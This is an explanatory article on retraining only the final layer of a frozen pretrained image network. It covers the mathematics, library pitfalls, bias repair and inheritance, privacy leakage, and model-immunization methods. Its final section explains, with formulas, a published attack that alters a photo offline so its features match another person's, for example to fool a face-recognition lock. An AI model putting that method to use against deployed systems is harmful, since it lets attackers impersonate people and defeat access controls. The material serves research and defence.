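# Retraining only the head of a frozen convolutional network: what it can change and what it puts at risk

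## How a new head is trained on frozen layers

Head-only fine-tuning adapts an existing neural network to a new task. A developer takes a network that someone else has trained on a very large collection of images, leaves nearly all of it unchanged, and trains only a small new final part on their own images. A few dozen pictures per category are far too few to train a whole modern network, but they are often enough to train the final part. Head-only fine-tuning is a form of transfer learning, which applies what a network has learned on one problem to another. Wang, Yao and colleagues noted in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018) that many software frameworks had made head-only fine-tuning their default form of transfer learning.

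The layers that stay fixed are the frozen layers, or feature extractor, and the final part is the head. The shared original network is the pretrained model, and the network a developer adapts from it is the downstream model. Wang and colleagues call these two the Teacher and the Student.

### From pixels to a feature vector

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, say three pixels by three. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. It repeats this across the whole image to produce a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembled the pattern in the filter's weights. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its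 right gives high values at one kind of vertical edge.

Between convolutions, the network applies a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The next layer runs its own filters over the previous layer's feature maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges. Later layers can respond to textures and parts of objects. Training sets the weights, and *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a hierarchy of spatial features that the network learns from raw pixels.

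Towards the end of the network, the grids become smaller and more numerous. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), the Keras library's guide to transfer learning, uses a network named Xception on images of 150 by 150 pixels. Each image enters the network as 67,500 numbers. The last convolutional layer outputs a five-by-five grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, and averaging over the 25 positions leaves 2,048 numbers. This list is the feature vector, written φ(x), where x is the image and φ stands for everything the frozen layers do to it. Single entries rarely have a clear meaning, but the list is useful because images of the same kind tend to have similar feature vectors.

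### What the head computes

A linear head turns the feature vector into one score per class:

s = Wφ(x) + b

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each class, and b is a list with one constant, the bias, for each class. The score of class j is the sum of the products of row j with the feature vector, plus the j-th bias. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ))

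where k is the number of classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the first class is correct in the example, the error is 0.41. If the third is correct, it is 2.41. The training program computes how this error changes with each weight and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. For a linear head the rule is short. Let yⱼ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let η be the learning rate, the size of the step. Then each row of W changes by

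−η (pⱼ − yⱼ) φ(x)

The row of the correct class moves towards the image's feature vector, and the other rows move away from it. The larger the network's error, the further the correct class's row moves. Under plain gradient descent, each row therefore ends up as its starting value plus a weighted sum of the training images' feature vectors.

With φ fixed, cross-entropy is also a convex function of W and b, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global minimum. This is not guaranteed when all the layers of a deep network are trained.

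### The procedure, and how small the trained part is

The pretrained model comes with a head for its old classes, usually the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The developer removes that head and freezes the remaining layers, then attaches a new head with random weights and one output per new class. Only the new head is trained on the new data. fchollet does this with 9,305 pictures of cats and dogs. Two classes need only one score, so the new head has 2,049 parameters (2,048 weights and one bias), while the other 20,861,480 stay frozen. After two passes through the data, the network classified 97% of held-out pictures correctly.

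A developer can train the head in two ways. The first is to pass every image through the frozen layers once, store the feature vectors, and train the head on them. fchollet describes this as much faster and less computationally demanding, since the frozen layers, which require most of the computation, process each image only once instead of in every training pass. But the stored vectors represent only the original images. Developers with little data often flip, rotate or crop their images at random during training, and each altered image needs a new φ(x). For that they use the second method, which runs the frozen layers on every image in every pass.

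In ResNet-50, one of the most common pretrained convolutional networks, a new head for ten classes has 0.087% as many parameters as the frozen layers. The open-source library PyTorch lists the network at 25,557,032 parameters with its 1,000-class head. The feature vector has 2,048 entries, so that head has 2,048 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,049,000 parameters, which leaves 23,508,032 in the layers below. A ten-class head has 2,048 × 10 + 10 = 20,490.

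### How many layers to freeze

Wang and colleagues describe a developer who builds a network of N layers by copying the first N − 1 from a pretrained model and adding a new final layer, then freezes the first K layers. Freezing everything below the head is one end of the range, where K = N − 1.

| Layers frozen | What trains | When Wang and colleagues recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| K = N − 1 (head-only) | The head | The new task is very similar to the old one; lowest training cost |
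| K between 0 and N − 1 | The head and some layers below it | The tasks differ more, and more data is available |
| K = 0 (full fine-tuning) | Every layer, starting from the pretrained weights | The tasks differ a lot; needs the most data |

The most accurate choice depends heavily on the task. Developers also combine them. They first train the head alone until it stops improving, then unfreeze some or all of the other layers and continue training. fchollet insists on that order because a head with random weights makes large errors, and if the lower layers are trainable at that point, the resulting large updates destroy their pretrained features. The Keras guide sets a learning rate of 0.00001 for the second stage so that the old weights change only slightly.

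Lack of data is the most common reason to retrain only the head. Medical images are a typical case because only specialists can label them; Phuntsho and colleagues describe the datasets as small, imbalanced and expensive to annotate. When data is limited, retraining more layers can sharply reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues adapted a 16-layer face-recognition network to 65 new people, using 50 training images per person. Accuracy was 97.69% when they retrained only the head and 19.1% when they also retrained the two layers below it. This is a single face task, so it can't establish a general rule for how many images are needed to retrain a given number of layers.

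Training only the head also takes less computing time. Wang and colleagues report that Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer network, took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors with about 1.28 million labelled images. PyTorch's *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* trains a head to tell ants from bees, with about 120 pictures of each, in 28 seconds on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, training the head takes about half as long as fine-tuning the whole network, because the program can skip the error calculations for the frozen layers, though it still has to run each image through them.

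Training only the head also saves storage when there are many tasks. At four bytes per parameter, the frozen part of ResNet-50 takes 94 megabytes and a ten-class head takes about 82 kilobytes. One set of frozen layers and a hundred such heads would therefore take about 102 megabytes, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would take 9.4 gigabytes.

### When frozen layers change anyway

The saving depends on φ staying the same, which does not always happen in practice. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard mean and spread. During training, such a layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images and updates a running average of each. After training, it uses the running averages instead.

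PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* tells developers to freeze part of a model by switching off gradients, the quantities from which the program computes weight updates. This fixes the weights but not the running averages, which have no gradients. A contributor explained in the PyTorch forum thread *BatchNorm with requires_grad=False and training=True in Validation* that a BatchNorm layer keeps updating these averages from each batch for as long as it is in training mode. Evaluation mode stops the updates, but PyTorch describes it as a separate setting that developers are responsible for. In another thread, *Model shows different predictions after training without weight update*, a user had frozen every weight of a network named DenseNet-121 and still got different outputs for the same input because the running averages had changed.

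PyTorch's ants-and-bees tutorial appears from its code to have the same flaw. Its section "ConvNet as fixed feature extractor" turns off gradients for everything except the new head, but the training function puts the whole network into training mode at the start of each pass. About 240 images in batches of four make some 60 updates per pass. By default, PyTorch keeps 90% of the old running average at each update, so after one pass the pretrained statistics make up 0.9⁶⁰, or roughly 0.2%, of the values the network will use. The damage is probably slight here because the pictures come from ImageNet and should have similar statistics. X-rays would shift the statistics further. If the developer saves the altered layers as the shared copy, every older head that relied on the original φ will receive different feature vectors.

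In Keras, by contrast, freezing a batch-normalisation layer also puts it into evaluation mode, so its statistics can change only once the developer unfreezes the layers for the second stage. fchollet warns that updating them then will "suddenly destroy what the model has learned". The Xception example has 54,528 of these statistics, nearly 27 times the number of parameters in the head. The safe method, set out on the course page *Transfer Learning*, is the same in either library: gradients off and evaluation mode for the frozen layers, gradients on and training mode for the head.

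Dropout causes a related problem. During training, a dropout layer sets a random share of its inputs to zero so that the network does not depend on any one of them. In evaluation mode it does nothing. If dropout stays on inside the frozen layers, the same input produces a different feature vector on every pass, so the head trains on noisy features. The saved weights contain no record of this, so finding out requires reading the training code.

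Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, did that for a study of EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Dani and Liebe (2026) had reported that retraining the last block of a pretrained model on unlabelled recordings, before training a head to detect seizures, gave far better results than linear probing, which means training one linear layer on an untouched model. For a model named CBraMod the reported gain was 29.5 points. (The scale is ROC-AUC times 100, the chance in percent that a random seizure segment gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50.)

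The released code left dropout on in the frozen model and connected the head to the wrong layer, one that reconstructs the input signal. With a linear head and those settings, frozen CBraMod scored 65.36 in the re-examination. With dropout off (evaluation mode) and the head on the correct layer, the same pretrained weights scored 92.00. Johny and Sankoorikal attribute 15.24 points of the difference to the choice of layer and 11.40 to dropout, with a strong interaction between them. The dropout noise in the model's output was 2.3 times as large as the variation between EEG segments, which makes the drop in score plausible. By default, the released code also did not start retraining from the pretrained weights. After they corrected this and the other two settings, retraining improved the score by 0.01 points.

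The numbers come from a test set of two patients, and Johny and Sankoorikal acknowledge that they chose the corrected settings after the fact. The case also concerns dropout, not batch normalisation, so it gives no estimate of the harm from drifting statistics. It does show that a badly run linear probe can make frozen features look much worse than they are. Training the head too briefly can have the same effect. For BIOT, the second model in the study, on another set of recordings, a linear head on frozen features scored 51.3 after ten passes with one fixed setting, and 73.6 after a search over 30 training settings with up to 500 passes. A convex error has a single lowest value, but the ten passes had not come near it.

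### The same procedure with transformers

CBraMod is a transformer, a type of network that uses computed weights to relate the parts of an input to one another instead of sliding filters over it. Transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of their role as pretrained image models, and head-only fine-tuning uses the same formulas on them. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, say that building on publicly available pretrained models is standard practice and that many applications therefore share one backbone (another word for the frozen layers). In their experiments, they freeze the smallest version of DINOv2, a family of image transformers from Meta, and train separate heads on it to classify images and to mark out the objects in them.

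The listed models have feature vectors of 384 to 1,536 numbers. A ten-class linear head has 3,850 parameters on the smallest model, which has 21 million frozen parameters, and 15,370 on the largest, which has 1.1 billion. Image transformers of this kind normalise each input separately and keep no running averages, so the batch-normalisation problem does not arise, though dropout can still cause problems.

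### Terms for attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer is enough. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and use them to compute how each pixel affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Access to a downstream model often falls between the two, because its head is private but anyone can download its frozen layers, which helps attackers.

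A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and its trigger is the pattern or kind of input that sets it off. Poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also just make the model worse.

Researchers usually report an attack's success rate and the network's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. To measure it for targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of images and counted how often they could get the first image of a pair classified as the second. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on ordinary, unaltered inputs. For backdoors, clean accuracy matters as much as the success rate, because a developer who tests a model only on ordinary images will see only its clean accuracy.

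## What a new head can and cannot make the network do

A new head can attach new meanings to feature vectors, but it can't change them. If two images x and x′ have the same feature vector, then

h(φ(x)) = h(φ(x′))

for every head h. It makes no difference whether h is one linear layer or a deep network of its own, or what data the developer trains it on. The attack that Wang and colleagues built, described in the next section, relies on this fact.

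Some of these collisions follow from the design of the network. Xception, for example, produces its 2,048 features by averaging over the 25 positions of its final five-by-five grid. Swapping the contents of any two positions leaves the average unchanged. A head trained to locate an object in the picture can therefore use only the positional information that earlier layers encoded in the 2,048 features.

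Feature vectors that are almost equal cause a milder version of the same problem. For a linear head, the bias cancels out of the difference between two images' scores:

s(x) − s(x′) = W(φ(x) − φ(x′))

If the two vectors differ in a single entry by only 0.01, the head needs a weight of 100 on that entry to make a score differ by 1. That weight also multiplies any noise in the entry by 100. The head can in principle separate the two images, but the distinction is unlikely to generalize to new images.

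### What a linear head can separate

A linear head has a second limit. It prefers class i to class j whenever

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·φ(x) + bᵢ − bⱼ > 0

where wᵢ is the row of W for class i. The boundary between the two classes is therefore flat: a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. Two classes are linearly separable if some boundary of this kind puts all of one class on one side and all of the other on the other side.

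Information can be present in the features without being linearly separable. Suppose one entry of φ is 1 if the picture contains a bicycle and 0 otherwise, a second entry does the same for helmets, and the new task is to flag pictures that contain exactly one of the two. The head must give a positive score to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a negative score to (0, 0) and (1, 1). For any linear score s with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b,

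s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

No linear head can do the task, because the left side would have to be positive and the right side negative. A head with one hidden layer can do it easily, so a developer can fix this kind of failure with a larger head. If two images share a feature vector, however, no head can tell them apart, and the developer would have to retrain the layers below.

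Training accuracy is a poor guide to what a new head can and cannot do. With 2,048 features, a linear head can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 2,049 images, as long as no image's feature vector lies in the flat space that passes through the others. A developer with a few hundred images can therefore easily reach perfect training accuracy, and can find out whether the features support the task only by testing on held-out images.

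### Head-only, partial and full retraining compared

Wang and colleagues measured how much these limits hurt performance in practice by adapting pretrained networks to four tasks in three ways. For partial retraining, they tried every possible number of frozen layers and reported the best result.

| Task | Pretrained on | Training images per class | Head only | Best partial retraining (layers frozen) | Full fine-tuning |
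|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | 2.6 million photos of 2,622 other faces | 90 | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16) | 75.85% |
| 1,000 people's irises | ImageNet | 16 | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| 43 traffic signs | ImageNet | about 910 | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ImageNet | about 60 | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

On traffic signs, training only a new head left more than a third of the test images misclassified, while retraining six of the sixteen layers reduced the error to about 4%. The pretrained network's later layers had evidently discarded or obscured distinctions that were still usable at its tenth layer.

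Full fine-tuning did 23 points worse than head-only training on faces. It can represent everything that head-only training can, because it could leave the lower layers unchanged. The deficit must therefore come from training millions of weights on 5,850 pictures.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity between the old and new tasks. Faces fit this explanation, since the pretrained network already recognised faces. But head-only training also did best on irises, even though that network was pretrained on ImageNet's everyday objects and animals, which look nothing like close-ups of irises. The iris task had the fewest images per class, so a shortage of data probably explains at least part of the result. With only four tasks and three pretrained networks, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

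I would also be careful with the flower figure.

On a smaller version of the same collection, with 17 kinds of flower, Wang and colleagues trained heads on five pretrained networks, including ResNet-50, and every one scored above 83.1%. Having fewer classes makes the task easier, but how the heads were trained may also matter. A measured accuracy is only a lower bound on what the best head could achieve. The EEG probes in the previous section, for example, gained more than 20 points from better training alone.

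Pretrained weights help a great deal even where head-only training falls short. With only 10 pictures per person, the pretrained face network reached 93.47% accuracy, while the same architecture starting from random weights did little better than guessing.

### A kidney-scan comparison, and how far it holds

A more recent medical result looks like strong evidence against frozen features. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze SuPreM, a transformer that its developers had pretrained on 9,200 abdominal CT scans to outline organs. A head has the same limits on a transformer as on a convolutional network. They averaged SuPreM's features over all positions at each of five depths and trained a linear classifier on each average to predict whether the left or right kidney was abnormal.

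The best of these probes had an AUC of 0.605 (60.5 on the EEG study's scale), while full fine-tuning reached 0.840. Liang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is needed to get a significant part of what the pretrained network can contribute.

The two figures aren't a clean comparison, however. The fine-tuned network received an extra input, a mask that marked the kidneys, cysts and tumours in each scan. The description of the probes doesn't name their input. Without the mask, fine-tuning gave much lower scores:

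| Input to the fine-tuned network | Fine-tuned AUC, mean of both kidneys | Lead over the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Scan cropped to the kidneys, with full mask | 0.840 | 0.235 |
| Scan cropped to the kidneys | 0.712 | 0.107 |
| Whole scan | 0.630 | 0.025 |

If the probes received whole scans, nearly all of the headline gap comes from the input. If they received cropped scans without a mask, a little under half of the gap comes from fine-tuning.

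Averaging over positions may also have reduced the probes' performance. The task depends on which side of the body a lesion is on, and averaging discards position. The fine-tuned network averages its features too, but fine-tuning can change its lower layers so that they encode the side before the averaging, while training a probe leaves those layers unchanged.

Another comparison in the study better supports its conclusion. With the same input and training, fully trained networks reached an AUC of 0.768 when they started from SuPreM's weights and 0.541 when they started from random weights. Among the frozen probes, the best scores were 0.605 and 0.544. The pretrained weights were therefore much more useful as a starting point for full training than as fixed features for a linear head.

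### Images unlike the training data

All these comparisons tested networks on images from the same source as the training images. On other images, the ranking can reverse. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on ten datasets that include a shift, such as from photographs to sketches. On average, full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate on unshifted data and about 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

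A small linear model shows how this can happen. Let the network's score be v·(Bx), where the matrix B plays the part of the lower layers and v is the head. For a squared error, one training step on an image x with target y changes B by

−2η (v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

If an input direction u is perpendicular to every training image x, then xᵀu = 0 and no training step changes Bu. Full fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not those of other inputs. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer matches the old features of a shifted image with a large component along u.

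Linear probing avoids this mismatch because B stays the same for every input. Its advantage depends on the shift being large and on the pretrained features also being good for the shifted images.

The formula also shows that larger errors produce larger changes in B, which supports fchollet's advice to train the head before the other layers. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, training in that order scored about 1 point higher than ordinary full fine-tuning on familiar data and about 10 points higher on shifted data.

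### Correcting a bias by retraining the head

Retraining the head can also repair a network that has learned a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95% of the training images of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of those of landbirds have a land background. A network can do well on such data by relying mostly on the background, and then fail on a duck standing in a field.

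Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on biased data in the ordinary way, then froze everything below the head. They trained a new head on a small set with equal numbers of images from each combination of bird and background. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from about 75% to about 93%, where worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination the network classifies least accurately. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where hair colour correlates with gender, it rose from about 47% to about 88%.

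A toy calculation shows why changing the head can be enough. Suppose φ has two entries, one that identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time and one that depends on the background. If their errors are independent, the best linear head weights each entry by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the entry agrees with the label.

In the biased data, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and gets a weight of 2.9, while the bird entry gets 2.2. For a waterbird on land the two entries conflict, so the total is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, which gives the wrong answer. In balanced data, the background agrees with the label half the time, so its log-odds, and therefore its weight, are zero. The same bird with the same features now scores 2.2, which gives the right answer.

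The repair works only if the frozen network's features already include an entry for the bird. The results of Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that networks that classify largely by background still compute good features of the bird. Someone must also know about the shortcut and collect images in which it fails.

### Biases that a new head inherits

Without such images, a bias in the pretrained model can survive the change of head. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted biases in pretraining data and also looked for natural ones in models pretrained on standard collections such as ImageNet. Both kinds could persist in the downstream model, even when the data for the new task was free of the bias.

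This is compatible with the Waterbirds result because a dataset can be "free of the bias" in two ways. Balanced Waterbirds data contains many images whose background conflicts with the label, and each of them pushes the background's weight down. A dataset can also be free of a bias because the misleading pattern never appears in it, but then it provides no evidence against the pattern when the head is retrained.

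This follows exactly from the training rule for a linear head, in which each step changes the rows of W by multiples of φ(x). If entry m of the feature vector responds only to the misleading pattern, and no training image contains the pattern, then entry m is zero in every step and its weights stay at their random starting values. A later image with the pattern will still shift the scores through those weights. Real features mix many patterns, so training may even give such an entry a large weight for an unrelated reason. A planted backdoor can survive a new head in a similar way, as a later section explains.

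A developer can clean the new dataset to remove the bias it would have taught. To counter a bias already present in φ, the developer has to know which misleading pattern to look for and needs examples that show that pattern alongside the correct label.

### Features that hold more than the original task needs

The extra information that makes repair possible also lets others use a network for purposes its developer never intended. Training penalises wrong answers but not extra information in the feature vector, and 2,048 numbers leave plenty of room for it. Telling two classes apart requires only a yes-or-no answer, but the shapes and textures that support it usually reveal other things about the image too.

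Song and Shmatikov (2020) call this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They found it in several image and language models. For example, a network trained only to classify faces by gender also learned to recognise race and individual identity. It could distinguish even races that were missing from its training data.

A trained network can threaten privacy in two ways. Some services run the first layers on the user's device and send only the features to a server, so that the server never receives the picture, but those features can still reveal sensitive attributes. Someone who has the network can also train a new head on it for a task that violates privacy, without access to the original training data.

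An obvious defence is to censor the features by training the lower layers so that a second classifier can't recover the sensitive attribute from them. Song and Shmatikov conclude that this can't prevent overlearning for some tasks, because the attribute can't be separated from the information the task requires.

The iris experiment shows that a new head alone can repurpose a network for a task it was not trained for. The network had learned to classify ImageNet's objects and animals. With a new head, trained on 16 images of each person, it picked the right person from 1,000 candidates 88.27% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

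### Making a harmful head slow to train

Developers who publish a network may want to prevent others from adapting it to a harmful task. The most thorough method would be to make φ give the same vector to inputs that the harmful task must distinguish, so that no head could do the task. But the failure of censoring suggests that this often can't be done without damaging the network's legitimate uses.

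In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try instead to make the harmful head slow to train. Model immunization is their term for altering a network before release so that it resists harmful fine-tuning but remains useful otherwise. They analyze the case where a misuser trains a linear head by gradient descent, the step-by-step method from the previous section.

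The speed of gradient descent depends on the shape of the error surface. With a squared error, that surface is a bowl, and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how steeply it curves in each direction. Let σmax be the curvature in the steepest direction and σmin the curvature in the flattest. Their ratio is the condition number:

κ = σmax / σmin

Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum along direction i by 1 − ησᵢ, where η is the step size. If η exceeds 2/σmax, the steps overshoot in the steepest direction and the error grows. At the safe step size η = 1/σmax, each step multiplies the distance in the flattest direction by 1 − 1/κ. Halving that distance takes about 7 steps if κ is 10 and about 690 if κ is 1,000.

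#### The definition

Zheng and colleagues study frozen layers that are themselves linear and multiply the input by a square matrix θ. Let X be the table of inputs for a task, with one row per example, and let K = XᵀX. Up to a constant, the Hessian for training a head on that task is

H(θ) = θᵀKθ

They write H_H for the harmful task and H_P for the original one. An immunized θ must meet three conditions, where I is the identity matrix and stands for training directly on the raw inputs:

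- κ(H_H(θ)) is much larger than κ(H_H(I)), so the harmful head trains more slowly than it would on raw inputs.
- κ(H_P(θ)) is no larger than κ(H_P(I)), so the original task doesn't become harder to train.
- The best achievable error on the original task stays about the same.

A two-feature example shows that one matrix can satisfy all three. Suppose K is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1 for the original task and 1 and 100 for the harmful one, so κ is 100 for both. Let θ multiply the first feature by 0.1 and leave the second unchanged. The original task's Hessian then has entries 1 and 1, so κ falls to 1. The harmful task's Hessian has entries 0.01 and 100, so κ rises to 10,000.

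The example works because the two datasets vary most in different directions. If one task's K were a multiple of the other's, the two Hessians would have the same condition number for every θ, so no θ could raise one while lowering the other. Immunization should therefore be hardest when the harmful task's data closely resembles the legitimate task's data.

#### The training objective

To find θ, Zheng and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of three terms, where ω is the head for the original task:

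R_ill(H_H(θ)) + R_well(H_P(θ)) + L(ω, θ)

L is the ordinary error on the original task. R_well is half the difference between the largest and the average squared singular values of the Hessian. The singular values of these matrices are the curvatures, so R_well is zero when all the curvatures are equal, and reducing it makes the bowl rounder. R_ill is the reciprocal of half the difference between the average and the smallest squared singular values, and reducing it stretches the harmful task's bowl.

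They prove that a sufficiently small step on R_ill alone raises the harmful κ, and that one on R_well alone lowers the original κ, provided the relevant extreme singular value is unique. The algorithm steps on all three terms at once, however, and they acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold for the combined step. In practice, balancing the terms depends on choosing suitable weights.

#### The results

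Zheng and colleagues tested linear models on house prices and MNIST handwritten digits. They then tested two deep image networks pretrained on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). They used recognising 196 car models and naming the country an image came from as stand-ins for a harmful task. They modified only the last two convolutional blocks of the ResNet and the last block of the transformer.

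| Model and harmful task | Harmful κ multiplied by | Original κ multiplied by | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | 18.9 | 0.053 | – |
| Linear, MNIST digits | 6.3 | 0.149 | – |
| ResNet-18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.24% → 62.36% |
| ResNet-18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.24% → 65.01% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.78% → 82.79% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.78% → 83.17% |

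For the linear models, the multiples are relative to raw inputs. For the deep networks, they are relative to the same network before immunization.

Both regularisation terms proved necessary. On house prices, using R_ill alone multiplied the harmful κ by 90, but it also multiplied the original κ by 72. Directly minimising the difference between the two condition numbers failed for 32 of 90 pairs of digits on MNIST, while the full method succeeded on all 90.

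The effect on the convolutional network is modest. If the number of training steps grows in proportion to κ, a 2.4-fold increase in κ means 2.4 times as many steps, and PyTorch's ants-and-bees head would take a little over a minute to train instead of 28 seconds. The network also lost almost six points of ImageNet accuracy in the retraining. Three alternative methods in the same test lost at least 4.4 points each, so most of the loss may come from something in the retraining that all four share. The transformer results are better for both training slowdown and ImageNet accuracy.

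The measurements for deep networks are also approximate. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues estimated κ from groups of 100 images, which can show curvature in at most 100 of the 512 directions in ResNet-18's feature space. The κ that governs training on the full car collection could be quite different. Zheng and colleagues also trained heads on the car images, and the heads on their immunized networks learned more slowly than those on any of the alternatives.

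#### What slowness does and doesn't prevent

In the linear theory, immunization removes no information. If θ is invertible, any head w that works on the raw inputs has an exact equivalent, θ⁻¹w, on the immunized features. The best harmful head is as good as before, but gradient descent takes longer to find it. The protection therefore depends on the misuser training by gradient descent and giving up before the head is good enough. It doesn't extend to training methods whose speed is independent of κ. The theory also doesn't cover a misuser who retrains the lower layers, because that changes θ.

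Even for gradient descent, a large κ doesn't guarantee slow training. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the usual formula is an upper bound on the remaining distance:

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

Here wₜ is the head after t steps and w* is the best head. A large κ makes the bound weak, but the actual distance between them can still shrink quickly. In the bowl picture, if the starting point differs from the minimum only along the steepest direction, one step of size 1/σmax reaches the minimum, however large κ is.

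Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive lower bounds on the error that remains. These show that training is sure to be slow if κ is large and the gradients along the path are small, so that the harmful task starts on a plateau. The harmful task can be far from solved even when the gradient is small, because the excess error can be as large as the squared gradient divided by 2σmin, which can be large when σmin is tiny.

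Their method, BECON, penalizes how much one small step of harmful training would reduce error on the harmful task. They apply it to large language models and report that the models resist harmful fine-tuning better and keep most of their usefulness. Their theory still assumes a bowl-shaped error surface, which full fine-tuning of a language model doesn't have.

*SOPHON* (2024), which describes an earlier method for making a pretrained network hard to fine-tune on a chosen restricted domain, reports much stronger resistance in image networks. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset had risen only from 10.0% to 14.3%, where guessing gives 10%. The highest accuracy among several architectures was 18.0%. Judged by CIFAR-10 accuracy, starting from the protected network was worse for the misuser than training from scratch. The protected network's accuracy on its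 original task was still 96.2%.

Such figures apply to a misuser who trains much as the defender expected. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunization methods, including the condition-number method on ResNet-18, against misusers who trained differently. Protection weakened substantially, and in many cases the network relearned the harmful task nearly as well as an unprotected one.

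## Misleading inputs computed from the public layers

An attacker who has a copy of the public frozen layers can alter a picture until its features match those of something else. The head receives only the features, so it classifies the picture as that other thing. Wang and colleagues built such an attack, which requires no knowledge of the head or its training images. The attacker prepares the picture offline and submits it to the downstream model once.

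### Matching the features of another picture

The attack starts from two images. The source, xₛ, is the picture that the attacker wants to submit. The target, xₜ, is a picture from the class that the attacker wants the network to report. For a face-recognition lock, these could be photographs of the attacker and of someone with access. The attacker looks for an altered source x′ that solves this problem:

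minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(xₜ)‖ subject to d(x′, xₛ) < P

Here d measures how much x′ visibly differs from the source, and P is the perturbation budget, the largest difference the attacker allows. The attacker runs x′ through the public layers, computes which pixel changes would bring its features closer to the target's, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 steps, which took about two minutes per pair of images on one graphics processor.

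The researchers measured visible difference with DSSIM, a score that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns and equals 0 for identical images. They chose the DSSIM limit for each task by looking at altered images and judging when the changes became noticeable. When they limited pixel-by-pixel distance instead, the attack often left tattoo-like marks on the faces.

An untargeted attack also needs target features. Wang and colleagues used five target images from different classes and kept the altered image whose features came closest to those of a target.

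### Why the head can stay secret

If the match were perfect, the result would follow from the last section, because any head gives the same output for two images with the same feature vector. A limited budget rarely allows a perfect match, but a near match is enough. For a linear head, a short calculation shows how near it must be.

Let t be the target's class. The target's margin over another class j is the difference between the two scores:

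mⱼ(xₜ) = sₜ(xₜ) − sⱼ(xₜ) = (wₜ − wⱼ)·φ(xₜ) + bₜ − bⱼ

The altered picture has the same expression with φ(x′) in place of φ(xₜ). When one margin is subtracted from the other, the biases cancel:

mⱼ(xₜ) − mⱼ(x′) = (wₜ − wⱼ)·(φ(xₜ) − φ(x′)) ≤ ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖ ‖φ(xₜ) − φ(x′)‖

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the margin falls by at most the distance between the two rows of weights times the distance between the two feature vectors.

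Suppose the target's margin over class j is 1.2, the weight rows for the two classes are 3 apart, and the attacker has brought the features to within 0.1 of the target's. The margin falls by at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, to no less than 0.9, so the head still scores the target's class above class j. The same is true for any feature distance below 0.4. If the target's class also scores above every other class, the attack succeeds.

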